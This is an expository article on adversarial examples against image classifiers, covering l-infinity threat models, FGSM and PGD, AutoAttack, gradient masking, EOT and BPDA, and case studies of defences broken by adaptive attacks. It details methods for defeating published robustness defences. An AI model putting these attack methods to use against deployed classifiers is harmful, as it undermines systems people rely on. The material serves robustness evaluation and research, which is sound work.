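# Adversarial training, ensembles, feature pruning and random noise as defences against l-infinity attacks

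## Adversarial examples and the l-infinity limit

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Most research concerns image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. A classifier can label an altered picture of a horse "ship" even though the picture looks the same to a person. The term dates from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which also reported that other networks often misclassified the same altered images, including networks with different layers or training images.

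This weakness predates deep learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, describes attacks of this kind on spam filters in 2004. It calls them evasion attacks, meaning that the attacker alters the input to a finished model but not the training data or the model itself. These attacks matter for security, and they are also useful for testing. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails once in a billion trials, whereas an attacker deliberately searches for the failure.

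Defenders have tried training on adversarial examples, combining several models, switching off internal features and adding random noise. Researchers must specify what the attacker may do before they can judge any of these defences.

### The threat model

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and may change. Carlini and colleagues treat it as part of the defence, because a claim of robustness without one is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. On CIFAR-10, the small-image dataset used in most of this work, the attacker usually accepts any wrong label. A targeted attack, which aims for one particular wrong label, is harder to carry out.

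In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's weights and the defence. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees at most the model's outputs. A black-box attacker can use a transfer attack, which means making adversarial examples on their own model and using them on the target. A defence that truly withstands white-box attackers also withstands black-box ones, but the reverse isn't true. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming a white-box attacker because, as in cryptography, a defence shouldn't rely on its method staying secret. They do allow some secrets, such as random numbers that the defence draws afresh at each prediction, as long as the attacker knows the distribution they come from.

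### Norms, epsilon and one pixel

A CIFAR-10 image is 32 by 32 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 3,072 numbers. Image files store each as a whole number from 0 to 255, and software usually divides by 255 so that everything lies between 0 and 1. Write δ for the list of 3,072 changes that the attacker makes. Three ways of measuring its size recur in the literature:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_1 = \textstyle\sum_i |\delta_i|$$

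The l1 norm is the total amount of change, the l2 norm is the straight-line distance, and the l-infinity norm is the largest single change. An l-infinity budget of epsilon (ε) allows all 3,072 pixel values to change at once, each by at most ε.

At the usual budget of 8/255, a value stored as 120 may become anything from 112 to 128. The maximum change is about 3.1% of the full range in either direction, which many papers write as 0.031. If every value in a CIFAR-10 image moves by the full 8/255, the perturbation has an l2 norm of about 1.74 and an l1 norm of about 96. The usual l2 budget on CIFAR-10 is 0.5, which *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set for its public leaderboard of robust models. *Don't Waste the Noise* (2026) gives 12 as the conventional l1 radius for CIFAR. The perturbation is therefore about three and a half times the l2 budget and eight times the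 l1 budget. Moving a single value by 0.5 stays within both of those budgets but is about sixteen times the l-infinity limit. These differences are one reason why robustness in one norm need not carry over to another.

### Why 8/255

The usual l-infinity limit for CIFAR-10, 8/255, is largely a convention. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained and tested their influential CIFAR-10 network at this limit. Other researchers then claimed robustness at 8/255, and attackers tested their defences there. Croce and colleagues later adopted it for RobustBench, reasoning that thresholds from the literature should leave the true label unchanged. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 98 models on the benchmark's CIFAR-10 l-infinity track by July 2026, against 20 on its CIFAR-10 l2 track. *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial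 training, justifies its choice of 8/255 as "similar to all previous works". For ImageNet, which has larger pictures and many more classes, RobustBench uses 4/255.

Two papers suggest that a change within the budget leaves an image's correct label intact. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured how far each CIFAR-10 training image lies from the nearest training image of another class. The smallest l-infinity distance was 0.212, nearly seven times the budget. The paper also proves that a classifier can in principle be both accurate and fully robust when classes lie at least twice the budget apart. *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) judged from sample images that changes become visible at 16/255 and that the class becomes hard to recognise at 30/255.

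In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) examined the 2,629 test images, out of 10,000, on which attacks at 8/255 still defeated their best network. Three members of the team and GPT-4 classified the attacked images and judged 727 invalid, because they now showed nothing clear or plainly showed something else. If people classify all the remaining images correctly, human accuracy on the attacked test set is about 90%. This is consistent with Yang and colleagues' finding that a perturbation within the budget never turns an image into another real photograph, since an image can become unrecognisable long before that point. The panel was small, but the result gives a rough ceiling for robust accuracy. A claimed score well above 90% at 8/255 is more likely to come from a weak attack than from an exceptionally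 strong defence.

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues instead that the standard attack at 8/255 is unrealistically strong and that even simple detectors catch its output almost every time. Real attackers also need not respect any norm. Carlini and colleagues concede this but defend the restriction, arguing that a model that fails against small norm-limited changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

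### FGSM and PGD

Both standard attacks use the loss, the number that training tries to make small and that grows as the model's answer departs from the true label. During training, the gradient of the loss shows how to adjust the weights θ. An attacker takes the gradient with respect to the image x instead, which gives, for every pixel value, the direction in which a small change raises the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced, takes one full-sized step:

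$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here y is the true label. The sign function keeps only the direction of each value's gradient, so every value with a non-zero gradient moves by exactly epsilon, however small its gradient. This is the right step under an l-infinity limit if the loss is close to linear over that distance, because moving one value less doesn't allow another to move more.

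The loss of a deep network usually bends. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many smaller steps of size α and computes the gradient afresh at each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{x^t} L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

S is the set of allowed changes, and Π clips any value outside the allowed range to the nearest edge. Implementations also keep every value within 0 to 255, so the result remains an image. The example below shows one step on three pixel values, with ε = 8 and α = 2 on the 0–255 scale. The attack is already under way, so the current values differ from the originals.

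| Original | Current | Gradient | After the step | Allowed range | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 127 | +0.40 | 129 | 112 to 128 | 128 |
| 200 | 197 | +0.002 | 199 | 192 to 208 | 199 |
| 3 | 1 | −1.30 | −1 | 0 to 11 | 0 |

The first value reaches the limit of its budget and stops at 128. The second moves the full two units despite its tiny gradient, and stays in range. The third would fall below 0 (black), so it stops there. The allowed range always centres on the original value; an attack that centred it on the current value would drift out of its budget over many steps.

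Mądry and colleagues started PGD from a random point within the budget, took 7 steps of size 2 in training, and used 20 steps for their hardest test on CIFAR-10. They also ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, so they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The conjecture is unproven and assumes that the gradients give the attack a useful direction.

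### Why tiny changes add up

Take the simplest classifier there is, one that multiplies each of the 3,072 inputs by a weight, adds up the results and answers "horse" if the score is positive. Let every weight have size 0.01, some positive and some negative. One pixel value moving by 8/255 shifts the score by 0.01 × 0.0314, or about 0.0003, which is nothing. But the attacker chooses the direction of each change to match the sign of its weight, so all the shifts push the same way:

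$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \tfrac{8}{255} \times 3072 \times 0.01 \approx 0.96$$

This attacker can lower an image's score from +0.5 to −0.46, which reduces a logistic model's confidence in "horse" from 62% to 39%. The attacker can't change the predicted label of an image with a score of 2.

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If each pixel value moves up or down by 8/255 with equal probability, the score typically shifts by about 0.017, which is about 55 times less than the attacker achieves. The attacker's advantage grows with image size. At 224 by 224 pixels, with weights of the same size, the attacker could shift the score by 47.

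Goodfellow and colleagues tested their argument on a linear model that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. For a linear model, FGSM finds the worst attack possible within the budget. It raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%, at the much larger budget of 0.25 that nearly black-and-white digits tolerate. They also argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they too behave almost linearly, but later evidence has weakened this claim. Networks built from common components are made of many linear pieces, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its FGSM version lie on different pieces, with more bends along the attack direction than along a random one. The original argument therefore shows how small changes can accumulate but does not fully explain why deep networks fail.

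### Non-robust features

A second explanation starts from the data. For Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, a feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average. It is robustly useful if it still does so after the attacker has made the worst allowed change to every image:

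$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\, f(x)\big] > 0 \quad\text{(useful)}, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in S}\, y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge 0 \quad\text{(robustly useful)}$$

A non-robust feature predicts the label, but the attacker can reverse it within the budget. The linear score above would be non-robust if its agreement with the label averaged 0.5, because the attacker can reduce that agreement by 0.96.

Ilyas and colleagues picked a new class at random for each training image, perturbed the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and relabelled it to match. To a person, every label in the new set looks wrong. A second network trained on this set still classified unmodified test images well, so the perturbations must have carried real information about the classes. In a companion experiment, they rebuilt the training images to keep only what a robust network responds to,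 and ordinary training on those images produced a network with considerable robustness.

If this is right, a network trained only for accuracy will learn non-robust features because they help it classify correctly. It would also explain transfer attacks, since separately trained networks learn similar features from similar data. This is a problem for defences that rely on several models failing on different images. It is still unclear how much of the phenomenon the non-robust features account explains. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether these features are useful in general, reasoning that if they were, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that some adversarial examples exploit no such feature. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", blind spots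 in one particular set of weights.

### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and proof

Clean accuracy is accuracy on unmodified test images. True robust accuracy is the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every allowed change, but computing it exactly is intractable for networks of useful size. Researchers instead report robust accuracy as the share classified correctly under the strongest attack they tried. This is an upper bound on the true value, so a better attack can only lower it. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues has a clean accuracy of 87.3%. Its accuracy is 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD, and 45.8% under 20 steps. Against 7-step PGD examples transferred from an independently trained copy, it is 64.2%.

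An empirical defence is judged by testing it against attacks, and is considered robust only until someone finds an attack that beats it. A certified defence comes with a proof that no allowed change to a given image can alter the model's answer. These proofs give a lower bound on robust accuracy, but the bound is often far below the accuracy measured under attack.

Four more terms come up when testing defences. Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients mislead an attack even though adversarial examples still exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs a defence's non-differentiable step unchanged but substitutes a smooth one when computing gradients. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages gradients over many random draws to attack defences that use randomness.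 AutoAttack, from *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), is a fixed suite of four attacks, three that use gradients and one that uses only the model's outputs. An image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds.

By that measure, the most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's July 2026 survey, which covers entries published up to 2024, reaches 75.28% robust accuracy at 8/255 and 93.6% accuracy on clean images. The best ordinary classifier scores 99.5% on clean images. All 98 models together average 53.44% robust accuracy and 87.49% clean accuracy.

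## How to test whether a defence works

A high robust accuracy can mean that a defence works or that the attack was weak, and the number looks the same either way. Researchers who re-examined published defences in 2018, 2020 and 2024 mostly found weak attacks, often in papers whose authors had tried to break their own work. Their methods add up to a rough order for testing a defence:

1. State the claim precisely enough for someone else to refute it.
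2. Run AutoAttack.
3. Look for signs of gradient masking.
4. Design an adaptive attack, one that uses full knowledge of this particular defence.
5. Run the attack until more computation stops helping.
6. Check in separate code that every perturbation stays within the budget.

Designing the adaptive attack takes most of the effort, and no fixed recipe covers it.

### Stating the claim

Athalye and colleagues give an example of a complete claim: 90% accuracy within an l-infinity limit of 0.031, against an attacker with full white-box access. Anyone can test it because the accuracy, norm, limit and attacker's knowledge are all specified. For a randomised defence, the claim should also include what the attacker knows about the random numbers.

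A claim of robustness shouldn't limit the attacker's computing time. A defence that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second. The claim also means little until the designer has finalised the defence and written down every setting. If the designer changes the defence after an attack succeeds, the new version must be tested with a new adaptive attack, because the old one targeted a different system.

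Published code and a trained model make a claim much easier to check, but old code often doesn't run. For *AutoAdvExBench*, a collection of defences for testing automated attackers, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gathered 211 papers that proposed distinct defences and linked to code. They could reproduce only 46, after a few hours' work on each. Outdated software libraries and missing instructions caused most of the failures.

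### Running AutoAttack

AutoAttack is an easy second step because it has no settings to tune. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein built it from four attacks that fail in different ways.

Two of the four are versions of Auto-PGD (APGD), a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size, and its loss often stops rising early, well short of the maximum. APGD starts with steps of twice epsilon to explore the allowed range, then takes smaller steps to refine the result. It checks its progress at set points, the first after 22% of the steps. It halves the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the last check left the step size unchanged and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving, it resumes from the best image it has found.

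The two versions of APGD differ in the loss they try to raise. One uses cross-entropy, the usual training loss. Write z for the logits, the raw scores that a network gives each class, and p for the probabilities that it computes from them. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss for true class y is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

If the network is almost certain of the right answer, p_y is close to 1 and the other probabilities are close to 0. Every coefficient then rounds to zero, so the attack has no direction to follow. A network can reach this state merely by producing large logits. The second version of APGD avoids the problem with the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss:

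$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{\max_{i\neq y} z_i - z_y}{z_{\text{1st}} - z_{\text{3rd}}}$$

The denominator of the DLR loss is the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. If the logits are 10, 7 and 4 and the first class is correct, the network is 95% confident and the DLR loss is −3/6, or −0.5. Multiplying all three logits by 1,000 changes no prediction and leaves the DLR loss at −0.5, but the confidence rounds to 1 and the cross-entropy gradient vanishes. AutoAttack uses a targeted form of the DLR loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.

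The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries random changes to square regions of the image, keeps those that help, and stops after 5,000 queries to the model. The three gradient-based attacks take 100 steps per run.

Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic models, meaning models with no randomness at prediction, in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one model. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. For the remaining model, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the reported figure, which the model's designers had obtained with an attack that used 180 random restarts and much more computation.

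Four of their CIFAR-10 results show why a single attack isn't enough. All figures except the first column are robust accuracies in percent, at 8/255 or the nearly identical 0.031:

| Defence | Clean | Reported | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training | 87.1 | 47.0 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 |
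| Adversarial interpolation training | 90.3 | 68.7 | 71.4 | 37.5 | 39.0 | 66.9 | 36.5 |
| A replacement for the cross-entropy training loss | 93.5 | 31.4 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 |
| k-winners-take-all activations | 79.3 | 52.4 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 |

The model trained with the replacement loss appears highly robust against APGD with cross-entropy but has no robustness against APGD with the DLR loss. FAB finds no adversarial examples against k-winners-take-all, while Square Attack, which uses no gradients, does better than the other three attacks. APGD with DLR was the most dependable single attack. Across the 49 models, it was never more than 12 points behind the best of the four, while APGD with cross-entropy was as much as 89 points behind.

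The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues lost only three points, and the most robust models in the study all used some variation of their method. But adversarial interpolation, which is also a kind of adversarial training, lost 32 points. A defence therefore still needs to be tested, even if it is called adversarial training.

Croce and Hein propose AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the ultimate attack. Low accuracy under AutoAttack refutes a claim of robustness, because anyone can check the adversarial examples, but high accuracy shows only that four fixed attacks failed. For models with random components, a variant averages 20 gradients at each step and omits FAB, one of the four attacks. It found lower robust accuracy than reported in all nine tests, by more than 10 points in seven.

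Some researchers still skip even this minimum. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, describe AutoAttack's findings in their background section but test their defence with FGSM, PGD and one older gradient-based attack. They report 52.9% accuracy under PGD on handwritten digits at a budget of 0.20. They didn't run Square Attack, which lowered the reported accuracy of all nine digit models in Croce and Hein's study, so 52.9% is probably too high.

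### Signs of gradient masking

Some test results are impossible if the attack is working properly. Athalye and colleagues list five that suggest gradient masking:

| Result | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| One-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones | PGD should do at least as well as a single step, so it has probably got stuck |
| Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box ones | A white-box attacker can do everything that a black-box attacker can |
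| An attack with no size limit leaves some images correctly classified | Without a limit, the attacker could turn the image into a picture of something else |
| Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none | Useful gradients should lead to examples that 100,000 random guesses can hit |
| Success doesn't rise as epsilon grows | A larger budget contains every perturbation that the smaller one allows |

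Mądry and colleagues' network passes these checks. For example, PGD lowers its accuracy more than FGSM does, and transferred examples lower it the least.

Masking has three common causes. A defence may contain a step with no usable derivative, such as rounding, a problem Athalye and colleagues call shattered gradients. It may use fresh random numbers at each prediction, so that a gradient from one draw misleads the attacker about the next. Or it may run a long internal loop that makes the gradient shrink to nothing or explode. Designers don't always intend to mask gradients. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a literature review and testing toolkit, cites 2025 work in which even TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, masked gradients at certain settings.

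The five signs also miss some cases. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Imbalanced Gradients*, studied attacks that raise the margin loss, which is the highest wrong-class logit minus the true-class logit:

$$\ell_{\text{margin}} = z_{\max} - z_y$$

An attacker can increase the wrong-class score minus the true-class score by raising the first or lowering the second, but these may require opposite changes to the same pixel value. The attack then follows whichever score changes more steeply, even if that direction doesn't lead to an adversarial example. In the paper's toy example, the input is a single number that the attacker can move by up to 2 in either direction. The true-class score falls steeply towards +2, so the attack moves there, but the classifier is still right at that point. The adversarial example is at −2, which the attack would have reached by following the wrong-class score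 alone. The gradients are smooth and non-zero, so they show no obvious sign of a problem.

Ma and colleagues therefore attack one term at a time, switch terms between restarts, and finish with the full margin. Against six of the 17 defences they tested, this lowered robust accuracy by more than 2 points compared with the best earlier single attack. A version that combined several attacks beat AutoAttack on most of the models. Ma and colleagues trace much of the imbalance to label smoothing, which means training towards labels such as 90% "horse" instead of 100%. The affected models include adversarial interpolation from the table above. Running PGD on the wrong-class logit alone is a quick way to spot the problem. If it beats PGD on the full margin, the usual attack has been following a bad direction.

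### Repairing the gradient: EOT and BPDA

Two standard techniques deal with most masking. For a defence that applies a random transformation t to its input, expectation over transformation (EOT) attacks the average output, using the fact that the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[f(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

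The attacker draws n new transformations at every step of PGD and averages the gradients. Averaging matters a great deal for l-infinity attacks because they use only the gradient's sign. If the gradient for one pixel value is normally distributed across draws, with a standard deviation ten times its mean, a single draw gives the right sign about 54% of the time. Averaging 100 draws raises this to about 84%.

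A 2018 defence resized each ImageNet picture to a random size and placed it at random in a slightly larger frame, which allows roughly 12,500 arrangements. Its designers attacked a small fixed set of arrangements, and the model still classified 32.8% of the images correctly. They called an attack on the full range "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues sampled from the full range at each step and reduced accuracy to 0%, even when they counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the model all ten times out of ten. The attacker doesn't need to try every arrangement, because a sample gives a good enough average.

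Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) handles steps with no usable derivative. Suppose a defence passes the image through such a step g before the classifier f. The attacker picks a smooth function g̃ that roughly matches g and computes

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx J_{\tilde g}(x)^{\top}\,\nabla_u f(u)\Big|_{u=g(x)}$$

where J is the matrix of g̃'s derivatives. The substitute appears only in the backward pass, which computes the gradient. Using it in the forward pass as well is simpler but works far less well, or not at all, because the attacker is then attacking a different model.

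Many defences try to clean the image without changing it much, so g(x) is close to x. The attacker can then use the identity function as g̃, which removes J from the formula. This crude approximation is enough to defeat JPEG compression and reduced colour depth. Each gradient is slightly wrong, so BPDA usually needs more steps than an ordinary attack.

Athalye and colleagues applied these tools to nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, all presented as robust to white-box attacks but without a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the attacks broke six of these completely and one in part. The two defences that withstood the attacks were adversarial training, which kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under l-infinity perturbations of up to 0.031, and a related method whose designers had made a much weaker claim.

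### Thermometer encoding

Thermometer encoding, one of the seven, shows how BPDA works and how a defence can make adversarial training worse. It replaces every pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, like the column of a thermometer. With ten levels, the value 0.66 passes the marks at 0.1 to 0.6 and becomes 1111110000. Its designers wanted to break up the nearly linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. The code stays constant between marks and jumps at each one, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and ordinary PGD has no gradient to follow.

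The designers wrote a special attack for these codes. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 0.031, a network with the encoding alone kept 50% accuracy under this attack, and one also trained on examples from the attack kept 80%. Examples transferred from an ordinary adversarially trained network cut accuracy to 67%. This black-box attack had beaten the white-box one, which was a warning sign already present in the designers' results.

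For BPDA, Athalye and colleagues replaced the jump at level k of l with a ramp:

$$\hat\tau(x)_k = \min\big(\max(x - k/l,\,0),\,1\big)$$

For a pixel value of 0.66, the ramps give 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16 and 0.06, followed by four zeros. They are non-zero, with a slope of 1, at exactly the levels where the code has a one. The gradient for the pixel value is therefore the sum of the gradients for the levels below it.

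With this change, accuracy for the encoding alone fell to 1% at half the original budget and to 0% at 0.031. Accuracy for the encoding combined with adversarial training fell from 80% to 30%. Ordinary adversarial training without the encoding keeps 47% at the same limit, so adding the encoding lowered accuracy by about 17 points.

The loss came from using a weak attack in training. Adversarial training makes a network resist the examples it trains on, so this network learned to withstand the weak attack but got little practice against stronger ones. Designers who combine a new component with adversarial training therefore need a strong attack on the whole combination before they train. They should also report adversarial training alone as a baseline, since otherwise a score of 30% might look like progress over an undefended network's 0%.

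### Thirteen more broken defences

By 2020 nearly every new defence paper included an adaptive attack, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, checked whether these attacks were adequate. They picked thirteen defences from leading conferences, each to illustrate a different idea, and substantially reduced the accuracy of all of them with their own attacks. Most of the defences were no more robust than the model they were built on. Twelve of the thirteen defence teams acknowledged that the new attacks worked, and the other didn't reply.

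None of this took new techniques. Many designers had borrowed an adaptive attack that broke some earlier defence without changing it to suit their own. Tramèr and colleagues group what they did differently into six themes, besides a general rule to start with the simplest attack and add complexity only when it fails:

| Theme | What the attacker does | Defences, of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack the full defence | Includes every step, especially any processing of the input, in the gradient | 7 |
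| Target the important parts | Finds the one or two components whose failure defeats the rest | 6 |
| Change the objective | Aims at a chosen wrong class, or copies the internal features of another image | 6 |
| Use a consistent loss | Makes sure that a higher loss really means a stronger attack | 5 |
| Change the optimiser | Tries more steps, more repetitions or a gradient-free search | 5 |
| Train on a strong attack | Checks whether a weak attack spoiled the adversarial training | 3 |

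An attack's objective is consistent if the image that maximises it defeats the defence. Suppose a defence combines a classifier with a separate detector that rejects suspicious images. An attacker might maximise the sum of two scores, one for fooling the classifier and one for passing the detector. The highest total may belong to an image that easily passes the detector but is still classified correctly, so the attack would fail even with a perfect optimiser. The attacker can avoid this by changing the image until its internal features match those of a real image from another class, such as a ship. The classifier should then label it a ship, and the detector should accept it.

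The attacks on three of the thirteen defences, ADP, EMPIR and error-correcting codes, are evidence about whether combining models helps. Overall, the results suggest that a competent attacker with known tools will probably break a new defence, so its designer should work through the themes before publishing. Tramèr and colleagues add that some of the ideas behind these defences may still have merit, but only a strong adaptive test could show this.

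### Running to convergence and checking the size

An attack has converged when more steps, restarts or random draws no longer lower the robust accuracy. Running many steps doesn't prove convergence, because PGD with a badly chosen step size can stall early and make no progress for the rest of a 1,000-step run. Plotting robust accuracy against computation is more informative than quoting a step count. If the curve flattens, trying several step sizes, or APGD, shows whether the attack has only stalled.

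Different attacks often succeed on different images, so the tester should combine them image by image and count an image as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack. Two attacks that each leave 50% accuracy may together leave anything from 50% down to zero. Reporting only the accuracy under the strongest single attack can therefore overstate robustness.

The attack can also be wrong, usually because its perturbations exceed the budget. The safest check is to save the adversarial examples to disk and load them in a second, independent script. That script confirms that no pixel value differs from the original image by more than epsilon, then runs the unmodified defence on each example. The second script should share no code with the attack, or both may contain the same mistake.

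### A case in full: "Ensemble everything everywhere"

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), by Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan, describes a defence that seemed to offer high robustness without adversarial training. The defence makes several copies of the image at different resolutions, adds random noise to each and stacks them into one input. Small classifiers attached to several internal layers of the network each score the classes, and a procedure called CrossMax combines their scores.

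CrossMax aims to stop one layer from deciding the answer. It subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest remaining score from that class's scores. Finally it takes the third-highest result for each class, and the class with the largest wins. In this invented example, an attacker has already captured layer 4 and given "dog" an enormous score:

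| Layer | Cat | Dog | Ship | Cat, adjusted | Dog, adjusted | Ship, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 6 | 1 | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| 2 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 20 | 0 | −19 | 0 | −15 |
| Mean | 5.5 | 9 | 0.75 | | | |
| Third-highest | | | | 0 | −1 | −3 |

A simple average would give "dog", but CrossMax gives "cat". Each class's final score depends on only a few entries in the table, and which entries those are can change abruptly when the image or the noise changes. A gradient computed before such a change may point the wrong way after it.

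In the published evaluation, the defence scored well under AutoAttack. Attacks that started from a plain grey image and followed the gradient towards a class also produced images with recognisable features of that class. Adversarially trained networks often behave this way, so the images seemed to rule out gradient masking.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, checked for gradient masking by plotting the loss around an image, and found it full of spikes. Fixing the random numbers made the loss much smoother, and averaging over many draws smoothed it partly, so randomness was clearly one cause of the spikes.

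They then applied Zimmermann and colleagues' unit test for attacks. The tester replaces the network's last layer and retrains it so that every test image is guaranteed to have an adversarial example nearby. A sound attack should find all of them. The attack from the original evaluation found only 60%, so its failures against the real defence were weak evidence that the defence worked.

Zhang and colleagues trained the defence on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with the designers' code and attacked it at 8/255. Each row below adds something to the attack in the row before, from the PGD row onwards:

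| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Examples made on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps and draws, different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Combined with a second attack based on APGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Plain PGD did better than AutoAttack, probably because a long run partly averages out the noise even without EOT. The largest single gain came next, when the attackers replaced CrossMax with an ordinary mean, attacked that simpler model and used the resulting images on the full defence. The simpler model broke easily, which could mean either that CrossMax supplied real robustness or that it only hid the gradients. The same images also fooled the full defence, so much of its apparent robustness came from hidden gradients.

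The final version used up to 400 steps with up to 100 random draws at each step, or as many as 40,000 gradients per image. It also replaced cross-entropy with a margin-based loss. Using more than 100 draws brought no consistent gain, and testers should look for this kind of evidence that an attack has converged. The second attack reached similar figures with a different method. It ran APGD with three times the perturbation budget of 8/255 at first, then twice the budget, and then the budget itself for the last 40% of the steps.

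These accuracies come from only 100 test images, with ten runs to allow for the defence's randomness. An accuracy of 11% on 100 images is compatible with a true figure of roughly 6% to 19%, which is imprecise but enough to show that 61.8% was far too high. A small sample is reasonable for an attack that needs a lot of computation if the aim is to refute a claim, but reporting the robustness of one's own defence requires many more images.

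The first version of the attack report contained a serious error. The attack ran in several stages, and each stage applied the 8/255 limit to changes from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image. After k stages, a pixel value could have moved by up to k times 8/255. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, found perturbations more than ten times the allowed size, with some as large as 160/255. Changes that large can alter what an image plainly shows, so the attack's results don't measure robustness at 8/255.

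The attackers fixed the bug Fort had found and adopted the two-script check. The corrected attacks produced the figures in the table. Fort argues that the defence keeps "non-trivial robustness" against properly limited attacks, and that these attacks often change the image in ways that make sense to people. Zhang and colleagues agree that some of the perturbations are interpretable but found others that are not. The remaining 11% accuracy is more than an undefended network would keep, but only about a quarter of what AutoAttack leaves for Mądry and colleagues' network. Interpretable perturbations are therefore poor evidence of robustness. An earlier defence, ME-Net, also produced them and turned out to be weak.

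### Automating adaptive attacks

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", since no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences. Researchers have since automated parts of the job. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) describes a program that searches through loss functions, sequences of known attacks, and changes to the network that make it easier to attack. The program can find a good combination of known techniques, but someone has to add each technique to the search first.

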